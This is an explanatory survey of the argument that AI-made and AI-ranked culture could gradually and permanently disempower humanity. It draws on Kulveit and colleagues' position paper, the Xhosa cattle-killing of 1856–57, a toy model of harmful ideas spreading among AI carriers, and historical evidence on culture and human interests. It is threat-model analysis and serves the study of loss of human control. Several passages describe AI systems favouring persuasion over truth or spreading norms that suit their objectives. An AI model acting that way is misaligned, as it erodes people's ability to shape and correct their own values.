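# The argument that AI-produced culture gradually disempowers humanity

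## What the argument says

Culture, in this debate, means everything that people learn from one another: beliefs, practices, values, art and media. People have always had to make it, choose among its versions and pass it on. Some AI researchers argue that this dependence on people kept culture at least partly compatible with human interests, and that the dependence may be ending. AI systems now write text, choose what people see and talk with them. If they take over most of that work, norms and values may change in ways people did not choose, toward what suits the systems and the objectives they serve. People might then lose the ability to reverse these changes.

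The argument is part of a wider thesis called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) posted the thesis online in January 2025 and presented a revised version that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. As a position paper, it defends a view using reasoning and historical parallels more than experiments. It argues that human influence over the systems society depends on could shrink step by step until the loss is effectively irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, even if everyone survives.

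### Gradual disempowerment in the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons large social systems serve people at all, whereas most earlier scenarios of AI catastrophe describe a system that quickly seizes control. People control these social systems explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human participation to function, which ties them to human preferences without anyone enforcing it. AI that replaces human labour and thinking can weaken both kinds of influence. It can also make an economy or a state more effective at pursuing its existing goals, including those that already served people badly.

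CBS News' October 2026 explainer *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part of the argument with an imaginary hammer factory. The owner would rather keep the staff, but a rival installs robots, customers buy the cheapest hammers, and the owner has to install robots too or close. Kulveit told CBS News that governments need citizens to pay taxes and fight in the military. He compared a state that runs on AI to today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most of their citizens for revenue.

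Culture has similarly depended on people as authors, editors, teachers and audiences. Kulveit argues in a 2026 essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, that it differs from the economy and the state in that economic power and the vote do not protect people whose preferences have changed. A population might keep all its property and elections, and use both to give up what it would earlier have defended.

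The three systems can also weaken one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts alter how people spend and vote. Suppose that companies which profit from automation pay for much of the media people consume. A public that comes to see AI judgement as superior then elects a government that delegates more to AI, and the same companies grow. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, goes further and argues that the spiral starts in culture, because people form there the values they use to govern the other two systems. The evidence for this stronger claim is thin. Sahoo says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but cites only one work, from 2014. The argument about culture depends only on the weaker claim that cultural change can stop the political and economic remedies from working.

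People disagree about how much the word "gradual" covers. One participant in the discussion of Kulveit's essay, who lives in Belgium, would reserve the term for futures in which nobody overthrows the Belgian government and multi-party elections continue every four years. On this view, scenarios in which robots kill people or seize their property belong to the older literature on takeovers and coups. This narrower use of the term is helpful when thinking about culture because it isolates the case in which every formal institution survives and only what people want has changed.

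The idea has a forerunner in *What failure looks like*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Its first part describes a world "going out with a whimper", in which machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that can be measured over short periods, such as persuading someone, than goals that can't, such as helping that person find out what is true. Society builds proxies for what it cares about, the proxies slowly diverge from those things, and there may be no single moment when people agree that matters have gone wrong. Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen even if researchers succeed, which is harder to establish.

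Wider audiences have mostly encountered the economic and political parts of the argument. The CBS News piece mentions the erosion of human creativity in passing but is mainly about jobs, skills, armies and states. An OpenAI employee, writing in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in autumn 2026, made a similarly structured argument starting from firms and markets, that each decision to delegate can make sense individually while all of them together forfeit human primacy. Kulveit suggests that culture gets less attention because people see the economy as something outside themselves, while their culture is part of their identity and they tend not to look at it too directly.

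### Language models, training data and ranking systems

Three pieces of technology come up throughout the argument. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write. Developers then train it further to give answers that human raters or other models score highly. Training data are the text, images and other records a model learns from. People made most of this material, but it now also includes output from earlier models. A ranking system orders the posts, videos or search results shown to each user, usually by predicting what that user will click on, watch or buy.

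Kulveit's essay gives a small example of a loop in which AI output passes through human attention and comes back as AI output. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, a tip it had taken from an eleven-year-old joke on the forum Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing her article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit says the article entered the training data, but it may equally have reached the systems through live web search, which many of them use while composing an answer. Either way, the loop produced a recipe that cooks would never have settled on by themselves.

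### The six premises

The argument about culture needs six premises.

1. Culture has stayed partly compatible with human interests because people had to make it, choose it and pass it on.
2. AI systems can take over these roles.
3. What then spreads is what suits AI systems and the objectives they serve.
4. People take up the resulting norms and values.
5. People fail to notice or correct the change, and aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent it.
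6. The loss can become permanent.

Premise 1 uses terms from the study of cultural evolution. A cultural variant is one version of an idea, practice or value that competes with other versions for people to copy it. A carrier is anything that stores a variant and passes it on. Until recently, only people could both carry variants and rework them. Kulveit says that ideologies can be parasitic. He claims only that their reliance on human carriers limited the damage, because variants that ruin their carriers tend to vanish with them.

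For premise 2, Sahoo divides the takeover into three kinds of displacement. AI systems can produce stories, images and analysis; they can select which of these reach an audience; and they can take part in culture as companions, tutors or debating partners, in place of the people with whom someone would otherwise have worked out what to believe. The printing press and the recommendation algorithm changed how people took part in culture without replacing them, whereas AI could in principle replace them. This could happen in stages. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, people can expect to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous systems.

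The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. It points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress, an empirical assumption that could turn out false. This probably matters less for culture than for the economy, because a factory without workers needs robots that do every task well, while a system can influence which songs or opinions spread long before it is better than people at everything.

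"What suits AI systems" in premise 3 does not mean that the systems want anything. Some variants may spread because models reproduce them easily or because they survive being passed on through training data. Others may spread because they serve an objective a company has set, such as increasing time spent on an app. Christiano's contrast between persuading people and helping them find the truth fits the second case, which requires neither malice nor an unusual AI system.

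Premise 4 connects the argument to human lives, since a strange culture that circulated only among machines would not change people's values. In the discussion of his essay, Kulveit listed several concrete cases when asked for them. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources. They might plug themselves into machines that supply constant pleasure, or accept ever tighter limits on their autonomy in the name of preventing harm. They might follow an ideology that claims to have solved morality and asks for sacrifices to fairly random ends. Tom Davidson, whose objections a participant quoted in the same discussion, doubts that such ideas would win out, because people will remain the main consumers of culture, own great wealth and have strong instincts against dying. Kulveit replied that culture helps set people's goals, so wealth does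 not protect them from bad ideas.

Premise 5 combines two claims. The first is that people will not notice the drift, or will notice and be unable to act. Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment self-concealing because people judge a culture by preferences that the culture has shaped, and Kulveit expects the process to "feel fine" from the inside. Christiano's post adds that a country that sees the problem and slows down may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. The second claim concerns AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its developers or users intend. A million assistants might each serve their own users faithfully without anyone having asked them to look after the norms that all their conversations together produce.

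*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI could end or permanently curtail human civilisation, states most exactly what premise 6 requires. People must lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, with no realistic means of ever restoring it. Heavy reliance on AI or a long period of reduced influence would not be enough. The existential conclusion depends on meeting this demanding condition. If premises 1 to 5 held but premise 6 failed, the result would be a bad period in cultural history, perhaps a very long one, from which people could still recover.

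### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well and their culture flourishes, but they steer a shrinking share of culture as a whole. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer understand, influence or benefit from the culture around them.

Proponents of the argument draw a comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous languages, ceremonies and arts persist there, some of them vigorously, within a much larger culture whose direction Indigenous communities do little to set. The parallel is imperfect. Colonial governments used force and law against Indigenous ways of life, which gradual disempowerment does not require. But the surrounding culture still depended on humans to carry it on, so it had to remain one that humans could live in, a requirement that a culture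 carried on by AI systems would not face.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares this distinction with Bales's 2024 account of three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment is closest to disenfranchisement, since people may have everything they want except a say in that future. Absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation, but neither kind requires domination.

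Both degrees describe whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* studies a smaller-scale problem that it calls situational disempowerment, in which a user, for instance, leaves an exchange with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not really the user's own. The paper describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive. A count of harmful conversations is therefore relevant to premise 4 but provides little evidence about premise 6.

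### Which premises are empirical and which are about values

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical. Researchers can measure how much of culture AI systems make and select, what kinds of content this favours, and whether people who use the systems come to hold different values. The remaining premises mix fact and value. Premise 1 is a claim about history, but testing it requires deciding what human interests are. A culture's alignment may mean how far it gives people what they want or how far it gives them what is good for them, and the two can differ. Premise 5 makes the factual claim that people do not notice a drift, but whether the drift needs correcting is a question of value, because a society that has come to approve of its new norms may say that it has learned something. Whether a change can be undone is also a factual question, but premise 6 calls the change a loss, which is a judgement.

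A commenter in the discussion of Kulveit's essay offered a thought experiment that shows how much depends on that judgement. In a distant future, Amy leaves most of her wealth to a digital copy of herself, which alters itself until it wants things she would never have endorsed. Bob avoids such risks and fills his planets with people who live much like today's Danes. Charles does the same, but rearranges his stars to sustain a hundred times as many people. The commenter thinks the gap between Bob and Charles matters 99 times as much as the gap between Amy and Bob, and that captured values are just one of many ways to waste resources.

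The conclusion follows for someone who judges a future by the total of good lives in it, but not for someone who cares who controls it. The Hyperdimensional essay takes the second view. It rejects a future under wise and kind machines, arguing that a person's standing never depended on having the best judgement. The two views differ most over relative disempowerment, which by definition leaves people living well. Someone who values only how well lives go has little reason to object to it unless it is likely to become absolute disempowerment.

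## How dependence on human carriers limits harmful culture

Kulveit's *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* uses cake recipes to illustrate premise 1, that human carriers limit culture. No cake recipe runs to millions of words, uses the notation of quantum field theory or kills the cook, because a recipe has to fit into someone's memory, hold their attention and leave them alive to pass it on. People rarely notice such limits because they have never seen a culture without them.

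### Three constraints on what spreads

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes the idea of competing cultural variants from Boyd and Richerson's work on cultural evolution. Its account contains three constraints on harmful culture, which work in different ways and can fail separately.

One limit is that a cultural variant has to appeal to the person who adopts it. It may be useful, like a recipe or a way of settling disputes, or it may stir the emotions or exploit a bias in how people think. This rules out variants that nobody would want, but it does little to stop harmful ones that people do want.

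Through group selection, a custom that badly weakens the people who practise it tends to disappear when their community loses out to others. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as an imperfect guardrail against the most extreme harm. It is slow, so a harmful tradition can last a long time. It also protects only the people who carry the culture. Kulveit says the worst ideologies that persist tend to direct their harm at other groups, and group selection does nothing to discourage that.

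The remaining constraint is that people deliberately steer culture. They teach some things and not others, criticise what they dislike, moderate what others publish and promote the values they hold. They can also watch what happens to those who take up an idea, and decide not to follow them. A participant in the discussion of Kulveit's essay pointed out that this check doesn't work for beliefs that the whole world adopts at once or whose damage is not immediate.

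AI carriers would affect each constraint differently. A variant that spreads among AI systems has to suit models and ranking systems, whatever people think of it. People can steer only the part of culture that they see and understand. The variant's survival also no longer depends on what happens to a human community. This last change matters most for the claim that harm used to have an upper limit, and Kulveit's historical example is about this change.

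### The Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, reported a vision. She said that if the Xhosa killed all their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British colonisers. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. According to Kulveit, the idea destroyed its carriers and vanished with them, which is why nobody believes it today.

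*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) gives the same two figures and estimates that 85 per cent of adult Xhosa men killed their cattle. At least another 40,000 people left their homes in search of food. The Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) puts the number of cattle slightly lower, at 300,000 to 400,000. Kulveit remarks that the Xhosa would have chosen the killing in a vote, and Peires's 85 per cent makes that plausible.

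Kulveit's essay mentions a cattle epidemic, but the causes were more complicated than it suggests. The disease, lungsickness, reached the Cape in 1853 on a ship carrying Friesian bulls and killed more than 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. Many owners were therefore killing animals they expected to lose anyway. Peires calls lungsickness a necessary but not sufficient cause of the movement, since it spread all over Africa without producing the same effect anywhere else.

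The British had already impoverished the Xhosa by the time the disease reached Xhosaland. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) describes how imperial troops burned crops and captured cattle during the war of 1850–53, leaving many Xhosa without a calf or a bag of seed corn. Sir George Grey arrived as governor in late 1854 and then appointed British magistrates over the chiefs.

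Chief Anta's was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part in the cattle-killing, and lungsickness never reached its herds. The Mfengu, who were allies of the colony, reported losing 90 per cent or more of their cattle to the disease, yet nearly all of them also refused to kill. The message's appeal depended on people's experiences and political position, so its virulence, the harm it did to those who carried it, was not a fixed property of the idea.

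Colonial policy also shaped what followed. The Cape government gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers or to its own black clients. According to Bradford and Qotole's *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)* (2008), the authorities under Grey justified taking most of Xhosaland by falsely claiming that the believers had wanted war. Labouchere, the colonial secretary, defended his government's record in Parliament, saying that Grey had supplied seed and that people travelling into the colony to look for work had received rations (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 December 1857 vol 148 c554*). Even by his account, some of the relief took people off their land and into farm labour. By the end of 1857, 29,142 Xhosa had registered for labour in the colony. Peires blames the colonists, and Grey in particular, according to the University of Cape Town's *Jeff Peires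 Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (2022).

Historians still disagree about parts of the story. Bradford and Qotole translated a debate from an 1888 Xhosa-language newspaper whose participants mentioned lungsickness in only one sentence and treated Nongqawuse as the central figure. Much recent scholarship has instead stressed the disease and her uncle Mhlakaza. The case is still consistent with group selection, because the Xhosa lost out to a competitor after adopting a ruinous practice. But the competitor had already weakened them and took their land afterwards, so the outcome doesn't show how much harm the idea would have done by itself.

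Kulveit's claim that the belief died with the community has two further problems. First, the community survived. Another participant in the discussion noted that the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Second, the belief seems to have ended because its prediction kept failing. Nongqawuse first set the resurrection for August 1856, and when it didn't happen, she and her uncle blamed the people who had kept their cattle. The movement survived more disappointments in November, January and February, then collapsed after a final one in May 1857. Many believers were still alive, so this looks more like people learning from evidence, after terrible losses, than like an idea disappearing because its carriers died.

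Part of the tradition did survive. Earlier prophets had given similar commands on a smaller scale. Mlanjeni, whose name the Xhosa gave to the war of 1850–53, had called for the sacrifice of only yellow and dun-coloured cattle. Peires writes that hope for a redeemer called Sifuba-sibanzi, the Broad-Chested One, outlasted the disaster and stayed powerful well into the twentieth century. The later prophecy he quotes foretells strife followed by lasting peace and does not order anyone to destroy food. This probably supports Kulveit's argument more than it weakens it. The version that demanded total sacrifice died out while milder ones survived, as one would expect if there were a limit on how much an idea can harm its carriers. But this is only one case, and the failure of the prophecy's predictions explains the outcome about as well.

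### Virulence and transmission

A similar limit applies to disease. A pathogen that takes more from its host can often make more copies of itself, but it also loses hosts faster, leaving less time to spread. Kulveit contrasts COVID, which spread well partly because most people it infected survived, with Ebola, which kills too large a share of its hosts too quickly to spread as well.

The level of harm that best helps a parasite or an ideology spread depends on how it is transmitted. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to AI personas, describes the usual pattern. Spread through close, continuing contact favours milder parasites, because the host has to stay well enough to keep meeting others. A parasite that can survive outside the body can be harsher, because the host only has to leave it somewhere. Competition between parasites inside one host also favours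 harsher ones. The trade-off therefore gives a reason to expect that harm will usually stop short of destroying the carriers needed for further spread, but it doesn't guarantee that diseases or ideologies will be mild.

Dependence on human carriers stops limiting harmful culture when there is a second kind of host. Suppose a virus lives mainly in bats and occasionally infects people. The number of people it kills barely affects how well it spreads among bats, so selection does not keep it mild in humans. Kulveit argues that AI systems are becoming a second host for culture. An ideology that passed mainly between AI systems could ruin the people who came across it and still spread.

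Ending culture's dependence on human carriers would remove a limit on harm, but would not by itself create pressure toward harm. *Persona Parasitology* accepts that AI-to-AI transmission involves no selection against harm to humans, but calls it "pretty unclear" whether the ideas would become harmful. The only reason it gives for expecting harm is that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. This is weak evidence, because animal viruses that cause pandemics are much better known than those that infect a few people and spread no further.

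### A worked example

A small calculation with made-up numbers can distinguish the two things. Let v be the harm that a variant does to the people who carry it, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible, and let s be the share of its spread that happens through AI systems.

- Spread by humans: √v / (0.1 + v)
- Spread by AI: √v
- Total spread: (1 − s) × √v / (0.1 + v) + s × √v

The √v in the numerator means that harm helps the variant spread, with diminishing returns. For example, an ideology that takes more of its followers' time and money has more to spend on recruiting. The denominator of the human formula represents the loss of carriers, with 0.1 for people who would have dropped out anyway and v for people the variant ruins. The AI formula has no denominator because, by assumption, ruining humans does not hinder a variant carried by AIs.

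With no AI involved (s = 0), the most successful variant has a harm level of v = 0.1, because any more harm loses carriers faster than it gains them. If AI handles half of the spread (s = 0.5), that level rises only to about 0.18. Just above s = 0.51, it jumps from about 0.19 to the maximum of 1, because the most harmful variant, which had been catching up as AI's share grew, overtakes the milder one. Someone who looked only at the most successful variants would have seen very little change before the jump. Other formulas would give a smoother path, so the exact threshold isn't meaningful. But a good record while AI carries a small share of culture is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

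If harm does not help an idea spread, √v becomes 1 in both formulas. Human spread is then 1/(0.1 + v), and AI spread is always 1. The idea spreads most when v is 0, however large the AI share, as long as people do some of the spreading.

| AI share s | Best v if harm helps spread | Best v if it doesn't | Lead of a harmless variant over the most harmful one, if harm doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
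| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 11 times the spread |
| 0.5 | about 0.18 | 0 | 5.8 times |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 times |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 times |

### Indifferent or hostile

A participant in the discussion of Kulveit's essay asked why ideas that no longer needed human brains should become hostile to people rather than "merely indifferent". The second version of the calculation supports this objection, since independence from human carriers does not make harmful ideas win. Kulveit needs a further reason to think that harming people would help an idea spread.

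He doubts that mass self-destruction like the Xhosa's is the most likely danger. He expects instead variants that persuade people to put large amounts of resources into spreading them through AI. Such a variant succeeds by using the resources people lose, so the √v in the first version is a fair description. The essay doesn't establish how many variants would work this way, which is an empirical question.

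Another participant took the objection further, arguing that an idea's effect on its carrier's survival is often delayed. Even among AI systems, the ideas that spread most may therefore simply be the ones language models are most inclined to repeat. Such ideas could be very strange without making the models more powerful or people poorer.

Indifference would still leave people less protected than before. In the last column of the table, the harmless variant's lead shrinks from 11 times to less than twice as the AI share grows, and it would vanish if AI did all the spreading. Chance or some unrelated pressure could then determine which variants people have to live with. The calculation also leaves out benefits, so it would give its best score, 0, to a culture that did people no harm but very little good. A process indifferent to people might produce such a culture, because it would stop favouring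 things that help them. Craft knowledge, currency and methods of resolving conflict often spread because they helped the communities that used them, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

However, the assumption that AI carriers lose nothing when human societies are ruined is too strong for the present. One commenter observed that people still maintain the hardware and produce the replacement parts, so an ideology that wrecked the societies running the data centres would lose its AI carriers too. To account for this, the formula for AI spread could become √v / (c + v), where a larger c means that AI systems depend less on people. The value of v that maximizes spread through AI alone is then c. The limit on harm therefore rises gradually as AI systems depend less on people, and it disappears only when they can keep themselves running.

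### Ideas that never needed Xhosa carriers

The participant who brought up the nine million Xhosa also argued that Kulveit's reasoning proves too much. Most of the world's ideas have never depended on Xhosa brains to reproduce, so by the same logic world culture should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival, and it hasn't.

One reply is that the prophecy did need Xhosa carriers, because they made up most of the people it could reach. This is true but doesn't explain why ideas from elsewhere did not become lethal to the Xhosa. Part of the explanation is the point about indifference, that an idea which doesn't need a group doesn't therefore tend to destroy it. The other part is that ideas which never needed Xhosa carriers still needed human ones. A farming method or a medicine that keeps people alive in one country will often do so in another, because their bodies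 need much the same things. The needs of people they never met therefore gave the Xhosa some indirect protection. AI systems don't eat or fall ill, so a culture that had adapted to them would offer people no such protection.

Indirect protection may be weak even among humans. The settlers' ideas about who should own the land spread among people who gained from Xhosa losses, and the ruin of the Xhosa did not slow that spread. The colonial side of the events of 1856–57 fits Kulveit's argument better than the prophecy does, because it shows people suffering from a culture that others carried. But the colony also wanted Xhosa labour, which gave it a reason to keep people alive, whereas AI systems might not continue to need human workers.

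A different commenter asked whether the argument already applies to social media, where platforms can spread ideas even if the believers aren't sane or powerful. They thought the most likely answer was that it does, and that the effects are bad but not existential. For AI, they guessed that the threat from ideas had a roughly 10 per cent chance of being existential if people had advanced AI advisers that did what their users intended. Without such advisers, they expected things to go wrong whether or not that threat was real.

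Social media is a useful but partial test because, although platforms store and rank posts, for most of their history people wrote the posts and other people had to read and repeat them. Writing had separated ideas from living believers long before social media. The Xhosa historian William Gqoba published an account of Nongqawuse's message in 1888, about thirty years after her movement collapsed, and anyone can still read it. Such a text keeps an idea available after its last believer has gone, but reworking the idea still took a person.

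## Whether human-carried culture ever served human interests

Premise 1 requires culture to have been at least partly compatible with human interests while people carried it. Kulveit and colleagues call today's large social systems "fairly aligned", meaning they broadly produce what people want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that these systems are just or satisfy everyone. A lot of historical evidence counts against even this modest claim.

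### Harmful customs that lasted

For roughly a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that bones broke, leaving the women in pain and often partly disabled for life. The communities that did this survived and grew. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie attributed the custom's persistence to the marriage market. A daughter with natural feet would struggle to find a husband, so even a family that hated the custom had a good reason to follow it. In the late nineteenth century, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Where families made these promises, the custom could disappear within about a generation.

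The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many more cases in *Sick Societies* (1992), arguing against colleagues who assumed that any long-lasting custom must do some good. One was Tasmania, where Aboriginal people gave up bone tools and stopped eating fish thousands of years ago, although they lived by the sea. Archaeologists dispute whether this left them worse off, which shows how hard it is to judge a custom from outside. Footbinding still shows that a harmful custom can last a long time.

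Models of social behaviour suggest how such customs persist. In *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality* (Richerson and Boyd, 1997), the key step is that people punish both rule-breakers and anyone who fails to punish them. Once enough people do this, individuals do better by following the rule, whatever its content. The paper's example is wearing a necktie to work, but the same reasoning applies to a cruel rule.

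A more radical view is that culture never existed to serve people. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a piece of culture that spreads by imitation, and argued that a meme may have its features simply because they help it spread. Susan Blackmore developed the idea in *The Meme Machine* (1999). Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) accept part of it. Because people learn from their peers as well as their parents, they write, selection can favour variants that harm the people who hold them. For example, a harmful idea can spread to a believer's friends long before it ruins the believer. But they add that people's tendency to copy the majority works against this, since it makes members of a group more alike and so strengthens selection between groups.

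This view weakens premise 1 less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues also say that cultural evolution doesn't aim at human welfare. They compare it to natural selection, which doesn't aim at animal welfare but still produced pain that helps animals avoid injury and pleasure that gets them to eat. On their account, any benefit to people is a by-product of culture's dependence on them. The sceptic and the proponent therefore agree about the mechanism but disagree about how much it has benefited people.

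### Rulers, churches and advertisers

Some people have always had far more influence over culture than others. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in *The Development of the Family and Marriage in Europe* (1983) that the medieval church gained land by discouraging adoption and forbidding marriage between relatives, which left more families without heirs. Historians have questioned whether the church intended this. The motives of twentieth-century advertisers are clearer. Advertising for the diamond company De Beers helped make diamond engagement rings normal in the United States, and cigarette companies used similar methods to sell a product that killed many of their customers.

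Richerson and Boyd describe when leaders are likely to exploit their followers. If leaders can punish people easily and keep most of what the group produces, they have a reason to gather as many followers as they can, and the followers will leave if they are able to. Followers' protection here comes from being able to leave, which serfs, slaves and children mostly couldn't do.

Smith's (2020) review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, finds that people evaluate their group's norms where they can and reshape them to suit themselves, rather than simply absorbing them. Since a person usually does better when the group does better, this often produces norms that help the whole group, especially when it is in conflict with another. But some people have no say in the norms imposed on them, such as the six-year-old girls whose feet were bound.

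Elites still needed many other people to cooperate. A bishop needed priests and parents to teach his rules, and an advertiser needed customers to buy the product and wear it in front of their friends. This gave ordinary people some power to refuse, though much less than the phrase "human control of culture" suggests.

### Evidence that culture helps people

The best evidence that human-carried culture has served human interests comes from practices that work even though the people following them may not know why. Aboriginal people in inland Australia had a tradition of preparing nardoo, a fern, so that it was safe to eat. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were intelligent and motivated but lacked that tradition, and they died there in 1861 after living largely on nardoo.

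Joseph and Natalie Henrich measured the benefit of one such tradition in *The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010). They interviewed women on Yasawa Island in Fiji about the foods they avoided while pregnant or breastfeeding, who had taught them what to avoid, and past cases of fish poisoning. The taboos targeted the most toxic marine species, including moray eels and sharks. The Henrichs estimated that following them cut a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. Women learned the taboos from their families and from respected people in the community. The Henrichs also found some taboos that gave no protection, which they attributed to the way people think about food and danger.

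This is one tradition on one island, and it had two advantages that footbinding lacked. Fish poisoning makes someone ill soon after a meal, so the connection is fairly easy to notice. A woman who avoids moray eel also benefits whatever her neighbours do, whereas a family that left its daughter's feet unbound was worse off unless other families did the same. Culture probably serves people best when harm is quick and visible and one person can avoid it alone. Much of what people care about most, such as how a society treats women or whether it goes to war, doesn't meet those conditions.

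Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, describes a more general argument that sociobiologists had made in culture's favour. If learned behaviour tended to reduce people's reproductive success, natural selection would have altered or removed the capacity for culture. Humans still have that capacity, so culture must on the whole have helped them.

Rogers's own model shows a gap in this reasoning. Suppose working things out for oneself gives a benefit of 10 but takes effort worth 2, for a net gain of 8. Someone who copies avoids that effort and gets nearly 10 as long as copiers are rare, because most of the people they copy have recently checked the facts. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and their information becomes out of date. Copying stops spreading once it is worth 8, the same as working things out. The population now has culture, but its average gain is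 still 8. Richer models, in which people copy selectively or improve on what they learn, can produce a real gain, but the survival of culture doesn't by itself prove that people gained from it.

### How slowly selection between groups works

Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies partly on competition between communities to remove the worst customs. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated how quickly this could happen in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). They used ethnographers' accounts of New Guinea before colonial contact, where small groups fought constantly and defeated groups often broke up.

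In the five populations with usable data in a 1995 study, between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups disappeared in each generation. Richerson and Boyd put the long-term rate at probably 10 to 20 per cent and calculate that a rare but helpful custom would take about a thousand years to become common. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* uses the low end of that range, 10 per cent every 25 years, from the same study.

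A simplified calculation gives similar results. Suppose that one clan in a hundred has a helpful custom, that only clans without it die out, and that the surviving clans split to replace them. If 20 per cent of the clans without the custom disappear every 25 years, half of all clans will have it after about 515 years. At 10 per cent it takes about 1,090 years, and at the lowest observed rate, 1.6 per cent, about 7,100 years. A real custom would only reduce a clan's risk of extinction. If it cut the extinction rate from 20 to 10 per cent, the custom would take about 975 years to reach half of all clans.

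Even these figures may be too optimistic. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, a blog post about why large states never formed on the island, Turchin points out that the groups dying out were clans, which are very small. Among the Mae Enga, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in a generation, but neighbouring clans shared a language and much of their culture. Whole language groups disappeared very slowly, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. Turchin concludes that selection between cultures there was weak despite intense warfare. He thinks it was much stronger on open land such as the Eurasian steppe, where one people could drive many others out.

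The New Guinea data also rarely show which customs helped a clan survive. When a clan went "extinct", most of its members fled to relatives in other clans, according to Richerson and colleagues, so a harmful custom could disappear without its followers dying. Societies can also change faster than these rates imply, by copying successful neighbours or by losing members to them.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes a more basic doubt about selection, held by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People usually learn from many others and from their own experience, so a particular version of a custom has no clear parent and no line of descent for selection to act on. If Sterelny is right, much of the fit between culture and human needs must have come from people using their judgement as they learned.

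Selection between groups is far too slow to have tested most of modern culture. Mass advertising, nationalism and television are all much less than a thousand years old. If they are compatible with human interests, it is mainly because people could judge and change them. AI would therefore remove little current protection by weakening group selection, but it could remove a great deal by replacing human judgement.

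### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that culture is already going wrong for reasons that don't involve AI. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he argues that competition still improves things that vary within a society, such as technology and business practices, because there are many firms and the bad ones fail. Competition can improve a society's most basic norms only if there are many separate societies. Most of the thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures that once existed have merged into national cultures, and then partly into a global one. Wealth and peace also mean that a society with bad norms rarely collapses. Meanwhile, conditions change quickly and activists keep changing the norms, so Hanson expects values to drift without correction.

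His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. He expects that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually replace the dominant culture if nothing changes.

Hanson's account of weakening selection is more persuasive than his evidence of harm. Low birth rates show that a culture is maladaptive in the sense that its members leave few descendants, but not that it makes their lives worse. Many women have fewer children because they have contraception, education and other things to do, so they seem to be getting what they want from their culture. But surveys in rich countries often find that people would have liked more children than they had, so some of the decline may be unwanted.

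If he is right, premise 1 was becoming less true before language models existed. Proponents could then no longer say that AI breaks a system that worked. They could still argue that AI makes an existing problem worse, since a society with little competition from other societies depends even more on its own members to notice mistakes.

### Aligned with whom

Whether a custom served human interests often depends on whose interests one counts. *Human cultures are primarily adaptive at the group level* defends the strong claim in its title, but mentions that cultural adaptations might instead benefit individuals or the cultural traits themselves.

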